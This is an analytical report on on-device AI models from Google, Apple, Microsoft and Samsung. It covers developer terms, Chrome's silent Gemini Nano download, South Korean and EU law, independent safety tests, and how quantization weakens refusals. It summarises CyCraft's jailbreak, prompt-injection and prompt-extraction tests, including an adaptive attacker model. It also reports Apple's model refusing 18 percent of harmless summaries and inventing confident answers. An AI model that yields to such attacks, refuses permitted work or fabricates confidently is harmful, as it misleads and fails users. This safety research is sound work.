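Google's first technical report on Gemini, in December 2023, described two versions of Nano, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, and gave scores for skills such as reasoning. Google now publishes model cards for its larger Gemini models. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has entries as recent as November 2026 but does not seem to include a card for Gemini Nano.

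Google checks the ready-made functions using other language models as graders, along with statistical measures and human feedback, according to thenote.app's *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*, a summary of a Google post. Google aims to keep the quality of summaries or proofreading consistent when the base model changes, and trains a new adapter where necessary. Microsoft leaves much of this retesting to app developers. Google's account concerns quality rather than safety, however, and developers who write custom prompts still have to test them on each generation of the model.

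Outsiders have more to examine in the fourth generation. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, call Google's open model Gemma 4 the foundation of Gemini Nano 4. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, the smaller of two Gemma 4 sizes for phones, E2B, became Nano 4 Fast, and the larger, E4B, became Nano 4 Full. E2B is less accurate, scoring 60.0 percent on MMLU Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 69.4 percent for E4B, according to Google DeepMind.

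A summary of the release titled *Gemma 4* reports that in automated and human tests with no filters running, Gemma 4 broke Google's content policies less often than Gemma 3 at every size and seldom refused harmless requests. These results are encouraging, but the comparison with Gemma 3, like Apple's preference scores for 2026, only ranks the models.

Gemma 4's model card cannot replace a test of the model on the phone, because Google optimises the model further and adds adapters before shipping it, and both steps can affect which requests it refuses. The filters, which were off in the tests, should make the complete system safer than the card suggests. Without a test of the whole system, nobody outside Google can tell whether these changes together make the system safer overall. The card also doesn't directly apply to the Galaxy S25 or S26, which run earlier generations.

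Still, researchers can use Gemma 4's published weights as a baseline. They could send the same few thousand prompts to Gemma 4 on a computer and to Gemini Nano 4 through an app on a Galaxy Z Fold8, then compare the failures. AICore's quotas would slow the testing, and Google's terms may discourage it.

### The terms for app developers

Outside developers who use these functions must accept Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025). Google bars them from using the model in clinical practice or to give medical advice, and from using preview versions in finished apps. It warns that the output may be inaccurate or offensive. Developers are responsible for how they use that output, and for how anyone they share it with uses it.

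Google's terms bar developers from using the model in an app that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. Taken literally, this excludes most popular messaging apps, since teenagers use them. Apple, by contrast, uses an app for children's stories as an example in its safety talk for developers. The terms don't cover Google's own apps, so they would not stop Google's keyboard from offering a 15-year-old replies written by the same model.

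It is also unclear whether the medical rule covers an app that rewrites hospital letters in plainer words. Such an app gives no advice of its own, but a patient may act on what it writes. If the app turns "do not take with food" into "take with food", Google could argue that the developer should not have used Gemini Nano for this purpose. The developer could answer that Google offers the model for summarising and rewriting.

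Google also forbids attempts to bypass the safety features or extract the model's weights. Google's *Terms & Privacy* (2025) generally bans reverse engineering, except where the law overrides the ban. The rule against bypassing the filters is awkward for independent red teams, because a researcher who tried to get harmful text past a filter through an app on a Samsung phone might break the terms while doing useful safety work.

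Google writes that these terms, "and no other agreement", govern any app that isn't Google's. If Samsung's own apps reach Gemini Nano through ML Kit, Samsung would apparently have the same responsibility for the output as a one-person developer. Samsung may well use another route, under a contract whose terms are not public.

### Galaxy AI and its suppliers

Samsung introduced Galaxy AI, a collection of features that use different models, with the Galaxy S24 in January 2024. At launch, Samsung announced that Google's Gemini Pro would write summaries in its notes and voice recorder apps, and that Google's Imagen 2 would power photo editing. Both models ran in Google's cloud. Samsung's research centres built the speech and translation models for Live Translate, which interprets phone calls. Phones sold in China used models from Baidu. In February 2026 Samsung added an assistant from Perplexity,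 a US search company, to the Galaxy S26.

| Feature | Whose model | Without a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Live Translate | Samsung's | The translation works once the owner has downloaded the languages |
| Summaries in Samsung Notes, at launch | Google's Gemini Pro | Does not work |
| Generative photo editing, at launch | Google's Imagen 2 | Does not work |
| Message rewriting in Google Messages | Google's Gemini Nano | Works |
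| Perplexity assistant, 2026 | Perplexity's service | Does not work |

Samsung may have changed suppliers since then, and it doesn't appear to publish a current list of which model runs each feature. Owners can restrict Galaxy AI to processing on the phone, which disables features that need a server. If summaries still work, the owner knows that a model on the phone writes them, but not whether it is Samsung's or Google's.

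Samsung has stated in the small print of its Galaxy AI pages that it does not guarantee the accuracy, completeness or reliability of the features' output. It has also warned that other terms may apply to features from other companies. An owner with a complaint may therefore have to find out which company supplied the feature to know which terms apply.

A summary in Samsung Notes might reverse a doctor's instruction. The owner was using a Samsung app on a Samsung phone and probably never saw Google's name. If a Google model wrote the summary, only Google can retrain that model. But Samsung designed the feature and can switch to another supplier's model, so it has more control than Dell has over Phi Silica. For the suggested replies in Google's keyboard, Samsung supplies only the phone.

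### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea, Samsung's home country, has regulated such features since its AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. The Act covers companies that develop AI and companies that build someone else's AI into their products. Samsung does both, so the Act applies to it even though Google trained the model.

For generative AI, the Act mainly requires companies to tell users in advance that a product relies on AI and to label what the AI generates. Realistic artificial images, sound and video need an especially clear notice. Samsung already puts a visible mark on photos changed by its generative editor. Labels help readers decide how far to trust a text, but a company can still comply if a correctly labelled summary is false.

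The Act's heavier safety duties, such as assessing risks throughout a system's life, apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A common estimate of that number multiplies a model's weights by the tokens in its training text and by six. For a 4-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that gives 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, about 1/400 of the threshold. The Act also sets special duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, but these don't include ordinary message summaries.

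The maximum fine under the Act as passed is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Samsung has to label its AI features in South Korea, but the Act does not require it to show how often a phone's summaries are wrong.

### The Chrome download

On a PC, Google needs no agreement with the device maker because Chrome downloads the model. Alexander Hanff, a privacy researcher, made the May 2026 complaint about this download and set out the evidence in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*.

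Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac on 23 April for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. A program opened each site and waited five minutes, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. Six days later the profile contained a 4-gigabyte file of Gemini Nano's weights. Hanff worked out how it got there from a macOS log of file changes, which Chrome cannot edit. Chrome had created a folder for the file at 16:38:54 on 24 April and moved the finished file into it 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome's own records contained the same model version and details of the Mac's graphics memory, which Chrome had read to decide whether the computer was suitable.

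The log is good evidence that no person requested the model, but weaker evidence that Chrome acted without any trigger, because one of the websites may have set off the download. A site normally has to use one of Chrome's AI functions to do this. According to Google, if scam detection is active in a new Chrome profile, a site may only need to check whether the model is available. Hanff's profile was a day old and was being used to visit popular sites one after another. Google also told Ars Technica that features of the user's account can be a factor (*Chrome's 4GB AI model isn't new, but you're not wrong for being confused*, 2026).

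This explanation hardly helps Google on consent, because a website's owner, not the computer's, would have made the request. In October, Hanff (2026) reported that about 30 of 100 leading English-language sites were using Chrome's AI functions to identify devices, to support Google's advertising, or both. A site can learn something about a computer from whether it has the model, because only fairly powerful machines qualify for it.

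Hanff's test did not cover what happens after the file is deleted. Hanff relied instead on reports from Windows users who had deleted the file and later found it back, and argued from Chrome's settings that a Mac would behave the same way. Google's help page supports the reports that the file returns, warning that deleting the files by hand does not prevent future downloads, as Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026) reported.

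### Hanff's argument from the ePrivacy Directive

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, covers any information that someone stores on a user's device or reads from it. Storing it requires the user's informed consent unless the storage is for transmitting a communication or is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

Hanff argues that the weights are information, that Chrome stored them without consent, and that the browser works without them. The first two points are strong. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data, so it does not matter that the file contains nothing about the device's owner.

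The dispute is about the exception. Google could argue that people who install a browser also request the updates and security functions that come with it. That argument is strongest for people who chose Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode, because they asked for more protection and the model helps provide it. Google added scam detection with Gemini Nano to that mode in May 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). The argument is much weaker for someone who never chose that mode and never clicked the writing tool "Help me write", because that person has not requested a service for which the model is necessary.

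PPC Land compares the case with a March 2025 ruling in which a German court required consent before a website could load Google Tag Manager. The comparison is useful because Tag Manager also arrives without the user choosing it. But websites use it mainly to load tracking and advertising tools, and a regulator may consider a model that stays on the device less urgent. A very strict reading of Article 5(3) would also cover many automatic downloads that few people object to, such as new spelling dictionaries.

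### Google's reply and the off switch

Google responded that Chrome had included Gemini Nano since 2024, that the model supported scam detection without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removed it when a device ran short of resources. Google had also begun rolling out an off switch in February. It told 9to5Google, "Once disabled the model will no longer download or update" (*Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI*, 2026). The site's writer found the switch on a Windows PC but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome.

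Hanff replied in a second post on That Privacy Guy that the law requires people to opt in, so a chance to opt out is not enough. Hanff also pointed to Chrome's internal settings, where one control both starts the background download and makes the off switch visible. By that account, an owner could not have refused in advance, because the switch did not appear until Chrome was ready to download.

By August, Google's help page said the download needs about 20 gigabytes of free space and an unmetered connection, although the installed model still takes up about 4 gigabytes. These conditions address some complaints about full disks and expensive mobile data, but they don't require Chrome to ask users before downloading the model. Turning off "On-device AI" in Chrome's system settings removes the model and stops Chrome from downloading it again.

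Google caused a further argument when it changed the text beside the switch, removing the claim that the on-device models run "without sending your data to Google servers". Hanff showed the change with two screenshots on That Privacy Guy. He suggested that the promise had been false, that Google was about to change how the model worked, or that its lawyers no longer wanted to defend the sentence. The design of scam detection offers a more specific explanation. Google said in 2025 that the model picks out warning signs from a suspicious page and Google's Safe Browsing servers then make the final decision, so the feature sends something to Google even though the model runs locally. If that is why Google removed the words, the old sentence was misleading about the feature it mentioned.

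### No known action by a regulator

No regulator had taken enforcement action over the download when ConductAtlas reviewed the case in May, and none seems to have done so since. Hanff's blog had mentioned no such action by late November.

Enforcement depends partly on which country's regulator receives the complaint. In April, Hanff had complained to Malta's data protection regulator about another program, Anthropic's Claude Desktop, which had installed files for other companies' browsers. According to Hanff, the regulator replied that the ePrivacy rules gave people in Malta no protection against technology companies based elsewhere. Other countries apply the rules more broadly. France's regulator has fined Google several times over cookies under the French version of Article 5(3), including €325 million in September 2025 in a case that also concerned advertisements in Gmail. It could investigate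 the Chrome download without waiting for Ireland, where Google has its European headquarters.

### Consent to the download and safety of the model

Hanff's complaint concerns whether Google may put the model on a computer, which is a separate question from whether the model is safe to use. Gemini Nano would be just as likely to invent a fact in a summary if the owner had consented to the installation. Google could also test the model thoroughly, publish every result and still break Article 5(3) by installing it without consent.

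Chrome delivers AI models and security updates through the same channel. While Chrome unpacked the model on Hanff's Mac, it also installed a new list of revoked security certificates, which helps the browser reject websites with certificates it should no longer trust. Minutes later it registered four smaller models, which Hanff identified as tools for checking text for safety and directing prompts. Google can use the same process to replace a faulty filter on millions of computers without asking users. If Chrome needed permission for every such change, many people would ignore the request and keep the faulty filter.

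Google could ask users for permission once, before the first download, and then deliver corrections automatically to everyone who agreed. Hanff's proposals are compatible with this. They include showing a dialogue before the first download or waiting until someone first uses an AI feature, and listing installed models with a permanent way to remove each one. People who refused would lose whatever protection the model gives against scams, so the dialogue would need to mention that as well as the model's 4-gigabyte size.

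Silent updates also make faults harder to trace. Chrome switches to a new model while the browser is running, and a website's code cannot look up which version it is using, though an Android app can. Suppose a shop's website uses Gemini Nano to summarise customer reviews, and the summaries start to leave out warnings about a dangerous heater. The shop would notice only by checking the summaries, and to find the model's version number it would have to open an internal Chrome page on an affected computer.

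## Independent tests of on-device models

Outsiders have tested Apple's on-device model more closely than Google's or Microsoft's. Since June 2025, an Apple framework has let developers send the model thousands of prompts for free, and researchers have used it to study attacks, bias and false answers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable safety test of Microsoft's Phi Silica or Google's Gemini Nano as they run on customers' devices.

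### Attacks on Apple's model

Within two weeks of Apple opening its model to developers, the Taiwanese security company CyCraft tested it on a MacBook Pro running the first beta of macOS 26. CyCraft compared the model with five others it considered similar in size: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, one adapted by DeepSeek.

The test covered three kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the model to write harmful text that it should refuse to write. CyCraft defines prompt injection as user text meant to override the app developer's instructions, and prompt extraction as an attempt to make the model reveal those instructions. Higher scores mean better resistance.

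| Attack | Prompts | Apple | GPT-4.1 nano | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 2,280 | 99.5% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Prompt injection | 196 | 70.4% | 69.5% | 55.1% |
| Prompt extraction | 300 | 75.9% | 51.7% | 44.1% |

The jailbreak score is for Apple's whole system, including its guardrails. CyCraft gave full marks whenever the guardrails returned an error, and the guardrails stopped most attacks before the model answered. If the other models ran without a filter, as seems likely, the comparison provides little evidence about Apple's safety training. A filter that blocked every prompt would also have scored 100 percent, because the benchmark had no harmless prompts to reveal false alarms. On prompt injection, Apple's lead over GPT-4.1 nano was about two prompts out of 196.

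CyCraft also tested Apple's advice to put the key words of an app's safety rules in capitals. The share of injections blocked rose from 70.4 to 76.0 percent, a gain of about 11 prompts. That is useful for so little work, but almost a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

In a separate exercise, another language model repeatedly reworded 50 harmful requests based on the Apple model's replies. CyCraft's staff judged that 13 of the 50 eventually produced technical detail that might help an attacker, and that five more were ambiguous. This 26 percent rate is not comparable with the 0.5 percent failure rate on jailbreaks, because the attacker adapted to each reply and the staff counted answers that were not overtly harmful. The result suggests that a fixed list of prompts understates what a persistent attacker can get.

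CyCraft sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI attacks, although its findings mostly favoured Apple. The age of the test is a bigger problem, because CyCraft tested a beta and Apple has since released new models with versions 26.4 and 27 of its operating systems.

### Confident false answers

A model that resists attacks can still mislead someone who asks an innocent question. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested Apple's model on 110 questions with a false premise, such as asking about a property of something that does not exist. The model declined to answer or corrected the premise 31 percent of the time. In the other 69 percent, it invented an answer and rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Gemma did this on 26 percent of the questions, Llama on 13 percent and Mistral's Ministral on 7 percent.

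The same model refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts, or 18 percent, while the other three refused none. But an AI judge found that 86 percent of its summaries were faithful to the source, compared with 68 to 81 percent for the others.

The paper reports that Apple's permissive setting did not reduce the refusals, and cites this as evidence that the problem goes beyond a badly chosen setting. That inference is doubtful because the researchers mostly used guided generation, which the permissive setting does not apply to. If they also used guided generation for the summaries, the setting could not have made a difference.

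Users had almost no way to spot the false answers. The model's stated confidence averaged 99 out of 100 on factual questions, whether its answers were right or wrong. Pandey and colleagues then trained a classifier on 15 features that a reader can see, including length, hedging and readability. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the classifier picked the correct one about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

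App developers can reduce wrong answers without Apple's help by asking the model the same question five times and withholding the answer if the replies disagree. On 76 false-premise questions, this cut the rate of confident made-up answers from 75 to 3 percent. On ordinary factual questions, accuracy among the answers shown rose from 43 to 83 percent, but the app answered only 28 percent of the questions. Asking five times also uses more battery and makes the user wait longer.

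In Apple's defence, it had told developers that the model was not designed for general knowledge, but that does not excuse the refusals, since summarising is one of the model's main purposes. The test used the general model available to outside apps, without the adapter Apple has described for its own summaries, so the results may not apply to lock-screen summaries. The bias study by AI Forensics has the same limitation. One of its experiments used real text, 200 BBC headlines. The Decoder reports that the summaries kept women's first names 80 percent of the time and men's 69 percent.

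### Newer models and other suppliers

The best outside evidence on the models in iOS 27 is a developer's comparison of two phones, posted on Apple's forum as *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*. The developer ran the same 50 tasks on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 Pro Max, both with the sixth beta of iOS 27. The newer phone completed 49 tasks and the older one 30. The older phone's model called the app's functions 222 times, compared with 67 on the newer phone, and some runs failed because the accumulated text exceeded the model's input limit.

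An Apple employee explained that the two phones run different models, AFM 3 Core on the iPhone 16 and Core Advanced on the other, and advised writing separate prompts for each. The comparison measured reliability, not safety, but because the model varies by phone, a test result for iOS 27 is incomplete unless the tester names the phone.

Outsiders have mostly tested open models from the same families as Microsoft's and Google's on-device models. The US Anti-Defamation League (ADL) tested how open models handled requests for antisemitic and other dangerous material. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84 out of 100, the highest in the sample, and Google's Gemma 3 scored 57, the lowest. These scores do not show that Phi Silica is safer than Gemini Nano, because Phi-4 is a different and much larger model than Phi Silica, and the scores do not cover the filters in Windows and Android.

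### How quantization affects refusals

The suppliers also compress their models, and recent studies of open models show that compression can remove many refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six models, none much larger than 7 billion weights, with less compressed originals. The table gives the largest change in any model's refusal rate, in percentage points, based on an AI judge's labels.

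| Compression method | Approximate bits per weight | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| K-quant, Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| K-quant, Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| K-quant, Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| K-quant, Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |

K-quants divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own step size, and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and protects them. The choice of method at about 4 bits made far more difference than reducing K-quants from 4 bits to 2.

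Ordinary quality tests often missed the damage. In ten of the 45 versions, text quality stayed about the same or improved, while refusals fell by 11 to 68 points on the paper's direct measure. Kadadekar also took four kinds of measurement inside the models, but none reliably identified the versions that had lost their refusals. Identifying them required sending harmful requests and counting how many the models answered.

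*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar split in medicine. Among the models compressed to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best on one medical exam, but its refusals of harmful medical requests fell the most, by 17.8 percent.

The number of bits at which refusals fail also varies. *Q-resafe* found that Llama 2 gave harmful answers more often at each step from 8 bits down to 2, with the steepest rise between 4 and 3. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studied compression of a different part, the working memory that stores intermediate results for text the model has already read, and found no setting that was safe for every model. A Qwen model's refusals collapsed at 6 bits, and Mistral-7B's weakened at 4. Refusals by Llama and Gemma models held until 2 bits, when 58 and 92 percent of them flipped, respectively.

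Apple's 2025 model stores most of its weights at 2 bits each, within the range of precision where open models often did badly. But these studies mostly compressed finished models, while Apple trained its model for compression. Suppliers can also repeat safety training after compression, and their filters may catch what the model no longer refuses. Their adapters could make the models more or less safe.

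Only Apple can compare its model's refusals before and after compression, because it has not released the full-size weights. Microsoft has published the 16-bit weights of Aion Instruct, so outsiders should be able to make the comparison once the compressed version reaches PCs.

### A census of Apple's smaller models

An iPhone also contains hundreds of smaller models that sort, rank and predict things in the background. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a study from a university in Kumasi, Ghana, counted 320 model files on a virtual iPhone with iOS 26.1. The files included 32 for voice services, 27 for ranking search results, 22 for managing power, eight for health and six for filtering text messages.

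The models reach the phone in three ways. Some are part of the sealed system software and change only when the owner updates iOS. Others come through a service that works independently of iOS and delivers different variants for comparison. The rest download on demand. Apple can therefore correct some models without waiting for a system update, but two phones with the same version of iOS may have different models.

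The text message filter is the clearest case of a possible risk to users. It separates promotions from "transactional" messages, a category meant for bank notices, delivery updates and the like. The researchers wrote ten phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Each classifier labeled eight or nine of them transactional, even with no disguise.

The filter's threshold helps explain this. In the US English version, a message is labeled transactional unless the model gives it a promotional score of at least 0.85. Agyemang and colleagues conclude that the filter detects advertising rather than fraud. Ten messages are too few to estimate a general error rate, and the team measured only the classifier's label, not where the message would appear on the phone. If the phone does file fraudulent messages beside real bank notices, some people may trust them more.

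The team sent Apple three reports. One concerned a system model that crashes any app that loads it, and the others concerned internal labels and storage addresses left in the model files. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because the issues did not cross a security boundary, meaning that they gave no one unauthorized access. The researchers agreed. They had chosen not to report the phishing result because they considered it a matter of how well the classifier works, not a security breach.

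### A privacy audit from public documents

Chung and Badhe, who both work for Google, rated the privacy controls of four components without testing them, using the companies' public documents and one published outside examination. The components were Apple's framework, Google's AICore, Microsoft's Recall, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests needing a larger model.

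The scale runs from 0 to 3. A 0 requires evidence that a control is absent. A 1 means a general control or promise, and a 2 means one designed for the specific feature. A 3 requires an enforced control supported by test results. The rating is "undetermined" where the documents left an important point open.

| Privacy control | Apple's framework (2025) | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's AICore and Gemini Nano | Microsoft's Recall |
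|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the data a task can use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits on mixing data and drawing inferences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Storage and deletion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Control and notice of actions and outside data transfers | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Accountability and review of changes | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

These ratings partly measure how much each company has published. A company with excellent unpublished controls would score low, and one with well-written documents could get a 2 even if the controls they describe failed in practice. Chung and Badhe specified tests that could find such failures but did not run them. They also rated only privacy, so a component could get a 3 in every row and still produce a made-up diagnosis.

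To check the method, one author and a Google colleague separately rated 20 items and agreed on 19. The paper does not treat this as proof of reliability, because 12 of the items belonged to categories in which all four components had the same rating, and because that author had designed the scale.

The authors' employer is a reason for caution, although the ratings do not favour Google. They disagreed only about AICore's accountability, and settled on the stricter answer, "undetermined". But the audit covers Apple's private cloud and omits Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute. The authors acknowledge that this limits comparisons between companies.

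### What an outsider can and cannot check

Anyone with a suitable device can send prompts to a preinstalled model and count the bad answers. Finding the cause is much harder when the weights are closed. Apple's framework returns text or an error without the probability of each word, so a tester can't see how close the model came to answering differently. Outsiders also can't retrain the model to test a proposed correction.

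Apple has been more open about its servers. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple gave outside auditors and selected researchers early access so they could check its privacy and security promises. That access helps them establish who can read a request, but not whether the model's answer is true.

Even a careful test is hard to repeat when model versions change. Pandey and colleagues did not record which build of Apple's model or system they used. Their paper appeared in August 2026, when developers could already run the iOS 27 models in beta, so it is unclear which generation gave the false answers. *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, a post on a personal blog, reports that Chrome had a Gemini Nano build dated 30 June 2025 on a computer with a graphics chip and one dated 14 August on a computer without graphics acceleration.

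Standard browser tests would not reveal a change in the model's answers, so an update could pass them and still make summaries less accurate. The tests cover the interface through which websites reach the model, according to *Intent to Ship*, a notice from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The model's answers can be too unpredictable to give consistent test results.

Researchers who find a fault may also have nowhere suitable to report it. Companies' bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, mostly exclude what a model writes. When Google launched one for AI in October 2025, it left out jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek, though it encouraged people to report them by other means. Apple asks researchers to name the security or privacy mechanism that the flaw bypasses, and a false summary doesn't bypass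 one.

Microsoft is a partial exception, because it accepts reports about some harmful content, including hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and unfair treatment of particular groups. It classifies these reports only as in or out of scope, without the severity ratings it gives security flaws. Its category for false information covers content created "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", so an accidental error in a summary would not seem to qualify, even if it led a patient to take the wrong medicine.

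## The EU Product Liability Directive, applied to a phone's AI summary

In the EU, a patient who takes the wrong dose because of a false summary may soon be able to claim compensation without proving that any company was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries that their defective products cause. It expressly counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. No court has ruled under it yet, so its effect on language models is partly uncertain.

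Suppose Lena, who lives in Germany, has missed a dose of her medicine. Her pharmacist writes, "Do not take a double dose if you miss one." Lena looks at her phone on a train with no signal, and the phone's own model has shortened the message to "Take a double dose if you miss one." She takes two tablets and ends up in hospital. The phone is a Samsung, Samsung built the summary feature, and Google's Gemini Nano wrote the text. To win a claim under the directive, Lena has to show that a product was defective, that she suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it.

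### Which phones the directive covers

As first published, the directive covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive it replaces covered products placed on the market before that date. Neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

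Under Article 4, which rules apply depends on when someone first supplies the product in the EU for distribution or use, not on when the customer buys it. EU product law usually applies this test to each individual unit. A phone that Samsung's importer delivered to a German shop in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules even if the shop sells it in January. An identical phone delivered in January comes under the new rules, and Lena's is one of these later phones.

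If Lena's phone were older, she could still sue Samsung under the 1985 directive, because a phone is a physical product whatever software it contains. Her claim against Google would be less certain, because it was disputed whether software alone was a product. She would not have the new directive's rights to evidence, and Samsung could escape liability by showing that the fault probably arose after it supplied the phone.

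A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 member states in August, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) covers nine of them up to late November. The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

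| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Parliament has passed the law | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Draft not yet adopted in late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania, Slovenia |
| Draft in August | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden |
| First steps in August, but no published draft | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known public progress in August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

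Some of the countries in the last three rows have probably made progress since. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company. But its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay. Bulgaria's draft would apply the new rules retroactively if parliament adopts it late, according to Wolf Theiss.

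### The model as a product and a component

Under Article 4, software is a product. The recitals, introductory notes that help courts interpret the articles, add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that its developer counts as a manufacturer. Google's Gemini Nano model is also a component of the phone, because a component can be anything, "tangible or intangible", that is built into a product or connected with it. Google charges phone owners nothing for the model, but the directive also covers products supplied free as part of a business.

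Samsung is liable for a component only if it was integrated within Samsung's control, which includes Samsung integrating it or consenting to another company doing so. Since Samsung built its summary feature around the model, it could hardly deny control, even though Google delivers the weights by download. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television sold as including a video app that the buyer must download from another company. The television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the app, alongside the company that made it.

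Under recital 18, however, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending a brand or not forbidding the component. If Lena had installed a summary app from an app store herself, Samsung would not be liable for that app's mistakes.

### Whether a dropped "not" is a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, not what Lena expected. It also considers how the company presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it.

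Samsung would say that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, that it labelled the summary as AI-generated, and that Lena could have opened the pharmacist's message with one tap. Lena could reply that people will foreseeably rely on a summary meant to save them from opening the message. The label would not decide the case, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Recital 32 also helps her, because under it a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

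The directive does not set an acceptable error rate. If the model reverses an instruction in one summary out of 10,000, and a million phones each summarise ten messages a day, it would reverse 1,000 instructions a day. Most of these errors would be harmless, since few messages concern medicine, but some would not. A court could reasonably conclude from these figures either that the feature is remarkably accurate or that it is unfit for messages about medicine.

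Lena's better argument is that Samsung could have taken precautions. A small program on the phone could check whether the summary omits a negation or a dose and, if so, display the original message. It would work offline and use little power. Article 7 prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists, so she could not rely only on a rival phone having such a check. She would have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect such a check for messages about medicine.

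The lack of a signal could also matter, because under recital 17 a product that relies on the internet can be defective if it "fails to maintain safety" when the connection drops. If the phone normally sent long messages to a stronger model on a server, and switched to the weaker one without telling Lena, she could argue that the switch itself was unsafe.

### The objection that a summary is only information

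Samsung and Google can raise a more basic objection, that Lena was hurt by a sentence, which is not a product. This could defeat the claim before a court even considers the error rate.

The leading case is *KRONE*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in June 2021. An Austrian newspaper had published a herbalist's column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, according to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*, and a reader who did so suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, so neither its publisher nor its printer was liable without fault, according to the press release on the court's *Judgment in Case C-65/20* (2021).

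The Court reasoned that the old directive covered physical goods and not services, and that the advice was a service. It also rejected the argument that bad advice made the newspaper itself defective. A defect depends on characteristics inherent in the product, according to 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), and the Court considered the advice unrelated to the printed newspaper.

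Much of this seems to fit Lena's case. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, the Court excluded inaccurate health advice that "concerns the use of another physical item". Lena's tablets are such an item, and Samsung could argue that its phone, like the newspaper, merely carried the words.

The new directive's drafting history also favours the companies. In the 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the recital on software excluded only source code, as "pure information". Under the broader final recital 13, information is not a product, and the rules do not cover the contents of e-books or media files.

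Lena replies that the product is the software, not the advice. In *KRONE*, the newspaper accurately reproduced a columnist's mistake, whereas her phone changed her pharmacist's correct instruction into a dangerous one. A closer comparison is an e-reader that deletes the word "not" from a correct medical handbook. The directive covers the program that altered the text, even though it doesn't cover the handbook's content. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and the false sentence came from executing the model.

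Recital 17 also supports her. It lists live traffic data for a navigation system among the digital services that can count as components. Traffic data is information that usually does harm only when a driver acts on it, so the legislators cannot have meant to exclude every danger that comes from what people read. The companies could answer that this is a special rule for connected services and does not extend to ordinary text.

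The reply is weaker when there is no correct original text. If Lena asked a chatbot on her phone how long to leave horseradish on her skin and it answered "two to five hours", the wrong advice would come from the model, as it came from the columnist in *KRONE*. She could still argue that a defective program produced the answer, but her case would be much closer to *KRONE*. A court could therefore accept a claim over a summary and reject one over a chatbot's advice.

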